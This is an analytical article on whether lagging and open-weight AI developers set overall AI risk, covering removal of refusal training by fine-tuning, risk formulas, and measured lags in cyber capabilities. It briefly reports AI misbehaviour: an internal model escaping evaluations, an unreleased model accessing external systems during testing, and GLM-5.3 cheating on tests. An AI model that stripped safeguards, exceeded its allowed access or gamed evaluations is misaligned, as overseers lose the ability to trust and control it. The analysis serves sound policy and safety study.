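# Lagging and open-weight AI developers as the least careful actors: how far they determine the risk

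## What is the claim that followers, not frontier labs, set AI risk?

Frontier developers are the few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI models are at or near the highest capability available at any given time. Followers are companies that reach the same level later. The lag is the time between the first release of a model at some capability level and a follower's release of a comparable one. Some followers sell access to their models over the internet, as frontier developers mostly do, while others publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and change.

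Much of the public argument about dangerous AI concerns the frontier developers, because they get to each new capability first. A competing view holds that their conduct matters less than it seems to. If whatever they build turns up elsewhere within months, and some of the people who then have it take fewer precautions, the danger depends mostly on those people. Government agencies, think tanks and safety researchers have argued for parts of this view. Put together, it is a chain of four premises:

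1. A capability that a frontier developer builds reaches other developers within months.
2. Some of those who receive it take fewer precautions than the frontier developer did.
3. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall them.
4. For some harms, one careless actor is enough.

For harms of that kind, total risk would then depend on the least careful developer, the one that takes the fewest precautions among all those able to build or run the dangerous capability. Caution by frontier labs would do little more than delay the harm.

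### How the premises fit together

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's estimates, puts the lag behind the frontier at roughly three to seven months, depending on the date and the skill measured. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found that safety practices differed widely between developers and between countries, with no commonly adopted standard. The argument that followers set the risk requires only one of them to be careless, so it could hold even if most were conscientious.

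Nobody can recall published weights. This is the least disputed of the four points, though people can dispute how much it matters. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that most users get weights from a sharing site such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of those companies. According to the article, a ban would push a dangerous model towards the dark web, where ordinary businesses would not look for it. That seems right, but a ban would do less to stop a determined attacker who has already saved a copy, and the article acknowledges that facilities and customers outside US jurisdiction are hard for US law to reach.

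The last premise holds for only some harms. If someone uses a model to help make a dangerous pathogen, the outbreak is no smaller because a hundred other models would have refused. But the harm from biased hiring advice grows with the number of people who take it, so the most widely used models account for most of that harm, whoever makes them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was considering harms of the first kind when it warned in *Public Safety* that publishing weights lets a wider range of actors, "including irresponsible and malicious users", draw on a model's capabilities and add to them.

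All four premises also have to be true of the same capability. A short lag in writing software does not establish a short lag in designing pathogens. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, bases its lag estimate on tests of cyberattack skills and warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from them. The spread of a harmless capability doesn't matter to the argument, however fast it is. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), says the risks could start to become significant in the future, when open-weight models match Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026 with unusually strong hacking abilities.

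Even if every premise holds, together they support only the claim that total risk cannot fall below the level the least careful developer creates, however careful the frontier developers are. Frontier developers can still add risk, for instance through an accident with a model that no follower can yet match. The claim that followers, not frontier labs, set the risk therefore also assumes that this minimum is high compared with whatever the frontier adds. Much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

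### What weights are, and two ways of giving access to them

A language model is a very long calculation. It converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, or parameters, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. People often call the weights the model's "brains" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

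The weights start as random values, and training improves them. In the first stage, pre-training, the training software feeds the model a passage of text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the right word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The second stage, post-training, makes further small adjustments using narrower material. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the announcement of two open-weight models, describes a typical sequence: pre-training on mostly English text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then reinforcement learning, in which answers are scored and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during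 post-training.

A model's skills and its refusals are both stored in the same numbers, its weights, and anyone who has the weights can keep changing them. Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it costs far less than building a model from scratch.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and runs the model on its computers. Users send requests through a website or a program and get text back. With an open-weight model, users can download the weights and run the model on any machine with enough memory. The smaller of OpenAI's two models, with 21 billion parameters, needs 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer has. GLM-5.3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs at least 217 gigabytes, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls the hardware hurdle brutal. People without that hardware can rent machines or pay one of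 the many companies that host open-weight models.

AISI lists several good reasons to publish weights: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a particular task, pay only for computing, and build on something that no provider can alter or withdraw. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Hospitals and laboratories can depend on an open model because it is permanent, but that permanence also worries the people who make the four-premise argument.

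### Which safeguards travel with a download

Safeguards are measures that prevent harmful use or behaviour, and they come in two layers. Developers train the first into the model. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pre-training text, then taught the models in post-training to refuse unsafe requests. The host, meaning whoever runs the model for users, adds the second layer around the model. Hosts monitor traffic for signs of misuse, run classifiers (separate programs that flag or block dangerous requests and answers), and ban abusers' accounts. If someone finds a prompt that gets past the refusals, the host can block it for every user at once, and as a last resort it can switch the model off.

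A downloaded model includes only the trained layer. The host's layer consists of software on the host's machines, staff who read its alerts, and a list of customers, none of which is in the weights. A person running the model alone at home has no reason to replace that layer. Anyone who offers the model to others can build a new one, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tells businesses that in some contexts they will need to if they want protection like that of OpenAI's own service.

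Refusal training stays in a model when its weights are released, but AISI describes it as "often easily reversible" for a person with the weights, because it is itself a small amount of fine-tuning that a little more can undo. Filtering the pre-training text leaves a gap in what the model has learned, so an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it. How much such methods can achieve is an open research question. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a researcher who works on making safeguards harder to remove argues that open-weight models are the most important place to apply this work and that existing methods can meaningfully reduce the risk. If so, developers have some control over what happens after they release a model, but only through what they do before releasing it.

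NTIA acknowledged that people may also get around a closed model's safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and they regularly do. But the developer of a closed model may notice and can respond. OpenAI said of its own open models that determined attackers could fine-tune away the refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

### Three kinds of actor

The word "followers" in the claim covers three kinds of actor, whose carelessness takes different forms.

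A closed follower trails the frontier but keeps its weights private and serves its model from its own computers. It can use both layers of safeguards, so it is careless when it doesn't use them, for example by skipping tests for dangerous capabilities or running its service without serious monitoring. The company can fix these failures quickly, and a government can order it to. The premise about recall doesn't apply to closed followers, so the argument is weaker for them than for anyone else on the list.

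For an open-weight developer, nearly everything depends on the decision to publish. The developer can be careless about what it leaves in the training text and about what it tests before publication. If it tests only the model as shipped, it misses the modified version that an attacker will run. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI made versions of the larger model that no longer refused requests, trained them on specialised biology and cybersecurity data as an attacker might, and measured what they could do. An open-weight developer need not be a follower, since OpenAI is a frontier developer that published models less capable than its best.

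Downstream modifiers change a released model and then use it or pass it on. They range from a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents to a hobbyist who removes the model's refusals and uploads the result. A modifier may remove safeguards on purpose, or may deploy an altered model without checking whether the safeguards still work. OpenAI called its document a model card instead of a system card because other people would build the systems and make their own decisions about keeping them safe. Some modifiers are serious laboratories. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that many Chinese developers built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, before they trained strong models of their own.

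Further training can add abilities to a model as well as remove its refusals. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training. Someone with enough computing power and skill could do the same to another company's open-weight model. A developer's tests at release therefore give a lower bound on what people will eventually get the model to do.

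### The main open-weight releases, 2024 to 2026

- July 2024: Meta released Llama 3.1-405B on the 23rd, the date in Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*.
- January 2025: DeepSeek (2025), a startup in Hangzhou, released R1 on the 20th and invited others to commercialise it freely.
- August 2025: OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the 5th, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- April 2026: DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 Pro on the 24th, with open weights.
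- June 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5.2, by AISI's dating.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on the 27th, as Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026).
- August 2026: Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on the 28th, according to KIberblick.
- November 2026: Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on the 5th.

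In the last three cases the company presented the model first and published the weights later. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 17 July as a service on its own computers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within three days demand exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers. For ten days Moonshot was a closed follower, able to monitor users and withdraw the model, before it published the weights and became an open-weight releaser.

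Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. The company said the model had become better at finding security holes than planned, and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards before release. According to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, the licence permits fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only from organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model to outsiders as a service. Almost all downstream modifiers are smaller than that, so they need no review.

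## When does the least careful developer determine the total risk?

Suppose several developers can build or run a dangerous capability, and developer i has a probability p_i of causing a catastrophe with it over some period. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them avoid a catastrophe is the product of the separate probabilities, (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) and so on. The probability of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

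P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

If nine careful developers each have a probability of 0.1% and a careless tenth has 5%, P is 5.9%. Eliminating the nine careful developers' risk would lower P only to 5%, while making the careless one as careful as the rest would lower it to 1%.

With a hundred careful developers instead of nine, the total risk P is 14%, and the careful ones contribute about two thirds of it. When the probabilities are small, P is close to their sum, so one developer dominates only if its probability exceeds all the others' combined. Cutting a careful lab's risk by one percentage point lowers the total nearly as much as cutting a careless lab's by the same amount, but the careless lab matters more because its risk is higher and can be cut further.

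A careless developer has a large p_i only if it is also capable. One that takes no precautions with a model too weak to help anyone has a p_i near zero. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, argues that carelessness and capability often go together because cutting corners helps a company compete. Its examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX and played them down. Both companies were already giants, so neither example is much evidence on whether a careless newcomer can catch up. Being behind may itself make a developer less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development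 in a simulated race, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have terms for totals that depend on one person. A public good is something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as flood protection. Economists usually assume that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities, the weakest link and the best shot. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to that paper, writes the weakest link as X = min x_i, meaning that the amount everyone gets equals the smallest contribution. His example, which *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* repeats, was an island ringed by dikes, where the sea comes in at the lowest stretch however high the others are.

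With a best-shot good, the largest single contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city behind several walls, where only the highest wall matters. Some safety research probably works this way, because once one laboratory publishes a reliable method of keeping models under control, every other laboratory has it too. Restraint in publishing weights is closer to the dike, because if ten developers withhold a dangerous model, their restraint achieves little once an eleventh publishes its equivalent.

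Hirshleifer expected people to free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, and the experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this. An islander who neglects the dike floods their own house along with everyone else's, and so has a reason to maintain it. The result offers little reassurance about AI developers, because it depends on all the contributors wanting protection. A developer that doubts the danger, or expects others to bear most of it, has less reason than the islander to take care.

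Varian found that when contributors to a weakest-link system differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability, because nobody else gains by making more effort than that person. Adding people makes the system less reliable, since each newcomer may have a lower ratio than everyone already in it. Varian also found that making people pay for any failure is not generally enough to produce the right amount of effort. Courts need to set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls below it.

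Extra caution by a careful lab lowers P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i) whatever the others do, because P depends on every developer's risk of an accident. A model in which only the lowest level of caution matters would wrongly treat that extra caution as pointless. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect free riding on safety because companies bear its costs while others share its benefits. They also warn that treating safety as everyone's responsibility must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers.

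### The unilateralist's curse

Publishing weights is a yes-or-no decision, unlike effort on a dike, which comes in degrees, and any one holder of a model can make it on behalf of everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed this kind of decision in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Their analysis holds even if no one is careless or selfish.

They imagine N people who could each take some action, such as publishing a discovery. The action has a true value to the world, V\*, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate is V\* plus a random error, and each acts if their own estimate is positive. When V\* is in fact negative, each person has some probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, and the probability that at least one of them acts is

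P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the earlier formula with equal probabilities. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V\* is −1, each person has a 16% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, because the most optimistic member decides, even if the group's average judgement is excellent.

This idea fits open release best of the three because one publication is enough, everyone receives the result, and nobody can undo it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is milder for reversible actions, so it applies less to a lagging developer that keeps its weights closed and can withdraw its service.

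The curse also changes the remedy, because urging the eventual publisher to care more will not help if it is conscientious and merely wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should discount a favourable estimate in proportion to how many others could act. In their worked example, the threshold for acting rises from zero for one person to 0.54 standard deviations of the error for two people and 1 for four. To apply this discount, a developer would need to know roughly how many rivals hold a comparable model, which is often hard to find out before they release it. Alternatively, the group could vote on whether to act.

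Real developers depart from the assumptions. They expect commercial gains from publishing, so they may go ahead even when they privately think it will do society more harm than good. They also read the same test results, which makes their errors less independent. The most serious objection concerns V\* itself. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle does not clearly do well when applied to history. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on that admission.

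The objection doesn't change the arithmetic. With enough holders, someone will probably publish whether publication is good or bad. For most models V\* may well be positive, in which case publication is welcome. A negative value is more plausible for the case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a model with expert knowledge of virology that could enable people without expertise to engineer a biological weapon.

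### Adding the lag

None of these formulas has any time in it. Followers get a capability later than the frontier does, so they have less time in which to cause harm with it. The hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time given that none has yet happened, makes it possible to include this. Write h_F for the frontier's yearly hazard from one capability and h_O for that of all followers combined. H is the number of years considered, starting when the frontier first has the capability, and L is the lag. The frontier is exposed for H years and the followers for H − L, so

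P = 1 − exp(−[h_F·H + h_O·(H − L)])

The sum in square brackets is the cumulative hazard, which nearly equals the probability when it is small. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If h_F is 0.1% a year, h_O is 2% a year, H is three years and L is half a year, the frontier contributes 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 and the followers contribute 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05, for a total of 0.053. P is then about 5.2%, and followers account for about 94% of the cumulative hazard.

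| Illustrative case | Probability over three years |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 5.2% |
| No frontier hazard at all | 4.9% |
| Lag doubled to one year | 4.2% |
| Follower hazard halved to 1% a year | 2.8% |

In this example, a frontier lab can reduce the total risk more by slowing the spread of the capability than by perfecting its own conduct. Adding slightly less than two months to the lag reduces the total as much as removing the frontier's hazard. Halving the followers' hazard reduces it far more than either change.

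The lag has little effect on which group contributes more of the cumulative hazard. Followers contribute more than half whenever h_O / h_F is greater than H / (H − L). For a six-month lag over three years, that threshold is 1.2, so followers need to be only a fifth more hazardous than the frontier. If the two hazards were equal, followers would contribute 45%. The 94% result therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that followers are twenty times as hazardous.

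### When the danger lies in being first

If the two hazards are swapped, so that the frontier has 2% a year and the followers 0.1%, P is 6.1%, followers contribute 4% of the cumulative hazard, and doubling the lag lowers P by about 0.05 percentage points. There is good reason to think some dangers are, like this, higher at the frontier. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. State hazard builds up each month for everyone who has such a model. If followers can learn from what happened, much of the step hazard falls on whoever goes first.

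OpenAI has reported problems of this second sort. In July 2026, it described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved in ways existing evaluations had not captured. Staff noticed because internal use was limited and monitored, and they paused access while they wrote new tests. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with capability, and the company held back its largest planned training run. Both incidents were contained, but a follower could not have caused them first, and rules about releases would not have prevented them.

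*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a race model of pure first-actor risk. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first transformative AI, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus that team's s. The losing teams' safety levels have no direct effect. Similarly, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the hazard depends on how far the more advanced of two firms has moved beyond what safety research can handle, and not on the trailing firm's capability. The common disaster hazard in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also comes from the frontier.

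Followers can still raise the risk in such a world without building anything themselves, because the leader takes less care when its lead is small. When all the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is its lead over the second team divided by e, a measure of how much the teams dislike losing to each other. If e is 1, meaning that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.2 produces a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

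The first developer and the least careful one may also be the same company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. The scoring rule c − s rewards teams for cutting precautions. Even so, when teams in the race model know their own capabilities, the most capable team wins in equilibrium, because everyone adjusts their precautions. Recklessness can make up for a small gap in ability, but it seems less likely to make up for a large one.

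### Four assumptions behind the numbers

The product formula and the lag formula both assume that developers fail independently. However correlated their failures are, P cannot be lower than the largest p_i or higher than the sum of all the p_i. For ten developers with a probability of 5% each, P is 40% if they fail independently and 5% if they all fail together or not at all. Some correlation is likely because developers use similar methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that a wide range of safety techniques may share the same failure modes, for example by working only up to a certain level of capability.

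If developers tend to fail in the same circumstances, the number of developers matters less. This weakens the argument that risk grows with the number of followers, but not the argument that the riskiest developer determines the total. If the other developers fail only in circumstances where the riskiest one also fails, P equals the largest p_i and the weakest-link description is exact.

Hazards are unlikely to stay constant either. In Gan's scenario, the hazard rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months of an 18-month period. A year of safety research at the assumed rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. At that rate, a follower six months behind would face about 60% of the hazard the leader faced at the same level, provided it had learned what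 the leader learned and used it, but a careless follower might do neither. Gan chose these figures for a scenario and does not present them as estimates, but the direction seems right for loss of control. For misuse, the hazard could instead start low and rise as people learn what a downloaded model can do.

The lag formula also holds society's defences fixed. In the worked example, a six-month lag lowers P from 6.1% to 5.2% just by shortening the followers' exposure. If defenders also used those months to halve the followers' hazard, P would be 2.8%. Most of the benefit of a lag may therefore come from how people use the time.

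Last, the formulas don't account for how severe each catastrophe would be. The followers' cumulative hazard in the example is about seventeen times the frontier's, so a catastrophe that began at the frontier would need to be about seventeen times as bad to contribute the same expected harm. A difference that large is unlikely if both events are large cyberattacks, but a permanent loss of human control would be far more than seventeen times as bad as an attack that kills 100,000 people. People who agree on every probability in the table could therefore still disagree about whose conduct matters more, because they expect different kinds of catastrophe or judge their severity differently.

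### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse fits the weakest-link pattern best, because attackers can use whichever sufficiently capable model will help them, however strong the average safeguard is. A second unguarded model therefore adds much less danger than the first, since it mostly serves the same attackers. Summing the developers' separate risks would count those attackers twice.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies similar reasoning to access. A sophisticated adversary may develop a model, steal one, distil one, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release, and has the capability as soon as one of these routes succeeds. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, so closing one helps only in proportion to how likely it was to succeed first.

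Commey separates adversaries who can strip the safeguards from a model from opportunists who mostly use what is easily available. In the paper's illustrative starting values, removable safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. The default behaviour of popular models therefore matters for opportunists, even when less safe models are on the market. The least careful developer's model also has to be capable enough for the task. Until lagging developers catch up, only frontier models have the new capability, so an attacker who wants it must steal one or get past its safeguards.

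The harm from most accidents adds up with use, as it does with biased hiring advice. A hospital whose AI system gives bad advice, or a company whose agent deletes its records, did not seek out the least careful developer, so the total risk is closer to the case Varian calls total effort, where the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's effort. The least careful developer determines the total only when a single accident could be large enough to account for most of the harm.

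For loss of control, the answer depends on what happens after someone builds a potentially dangerous system safely. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first such AI will be powerful enough to transform the world, so the race ends there. Gan likewise assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, for example because a system still under control at that point could help to align its successors. On either assumption, the risk depends almost entirely on the care taken by the first developer to build such a system.

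If the first developer's success does not protect anyone else, each later developer runs its own risk of losing control, with whatever precautions it chooses. Care at the frontier then only delays the risk until other developers catch up, and the least careful developer determines it much as it determines the risk of misuse. To avoid that, the first developer to succeed would have to share methods that careless developers are willing to use, build defences that work against other developers' systems, or stop those developers from building them.

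## How many months behind the frontier are the followers?

The half-year lag in the worked example was an assumption. Several groups have since measured the lag, and their estimates for the best open-weight models range from about three to eight months. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they test the models and which dates they compare.

### Calculating a lag

An evaluator gives the follower's model a set of tests, finds the earliest frontier model that did equally well on them, and subtracts that model's release date from the follower's.

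AISI began its tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, with 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular cybersecurity skill, such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026, 131 days (a little over four months) earlier. The two models performed similarly at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks for experts with ten years' experience.

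AISI then tested the models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. That comparison gives a lag of 204 days, or nearly seven months. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats this longer estimate as weaker evidence.

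The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated the same model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI also found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, but its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore four, six or seven months behind, depending on the skill.

Exact ties are rare, so evaluators also need a rule for scores that fall between those of two frontier models. Suppose the best model scored 100 in January and a new one scored 120 in May, and a follower scores 110 in July. The follower has beaten January's model, so it is less than six months behind, but it hasn't reached May's, so it is more than two months behind. The evaluator's rule determines which figure between two and six months gets reported.

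### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it measured how long the best open-weight models took to reach the same scores as the best closed models. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, but the lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

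In a May 2026 update, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. To test significance, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This rule is generous to followers. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rose to six months.

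Epoch AI describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger than the earlier one. That may be right, but the method changed between the two estimates, and four months is well inside the earlier interval.

CAISI arrived at a longer lag, about eight months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a technique from exam design, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If model i has ability θ_i and task j has difficulty δ_j, the probability that the model succeeds is

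p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that equals 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI chose the values that best fit the results, weighting cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. GPT-5.5, released a day before DeepSeek's model, scored 1260. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

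DeepSeek's own results differed from CAISI's. On the benchmarks the company chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. I trust CAISI's figure more because CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance and some of its questions were not public.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long open-weight models took to overtake an early leader in each period of AI development. DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current period, in which models work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six, which agrees with CAISI. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period. Three periods are limited evidence for such a rule, and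 the frontier has already advanced by the time a follower passes the early leader.

A follower can trail the leader and still be ahead of some frontier developers. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks new models, noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points at release, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Opus 5.5.

### Estimates for cyberattacks

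AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills overall, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other model AISI tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but more than seven months behind on the cyber range The Last Ones. There it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the cyber frontier when it came out.

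Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did not clearly shorten the lag. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so their results do not show that the gap has widened again.

UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the models' skill but does not give a lag in months. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had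 completed it in six and seven of ten.

The gap was wider in writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. The institutes gave each model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best US models achieved it for about 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. When partial progress was also counted, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2% (also reported in Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The institutes called the work preliminary, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on this one benchmark.

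Later tests of GLM-5.3 found a large improvement. CAISI's September assessment rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published by Anthropic. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

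The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, and the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as cheating. Evaluators who miss such behaviour will credit a model with skills it doesn't have, and so underestimate how far it lags behind the frontier.

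### The missing estimate for biology

CAISI tested how often, and in how much detail, GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the results don't measure any lag in dangerous biological skills.

CAISI's general science tests include biology, and the gaps on them are modest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On the olympiad problems in FrontierScience, they scored 74.5% and 83%. But a model can pass a science exam without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work, and that guidance matters more for making a pathogen. Pathogens are the clearest case in which one careless actor is enough, and the claim that the relevant capabilities spread within months rests mostly on analogy with other skills.

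### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Model | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | General | 3.5 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models of 2026 | General | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
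| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Some of the differences are real, because the models and skills differ. Others come from the tests, and probably most of all from whether a benchmark is public or private. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark, and even if they keep those questions out of the training data, they can train on very similar tasks, which raises the score faster than the underlying skill. In one forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

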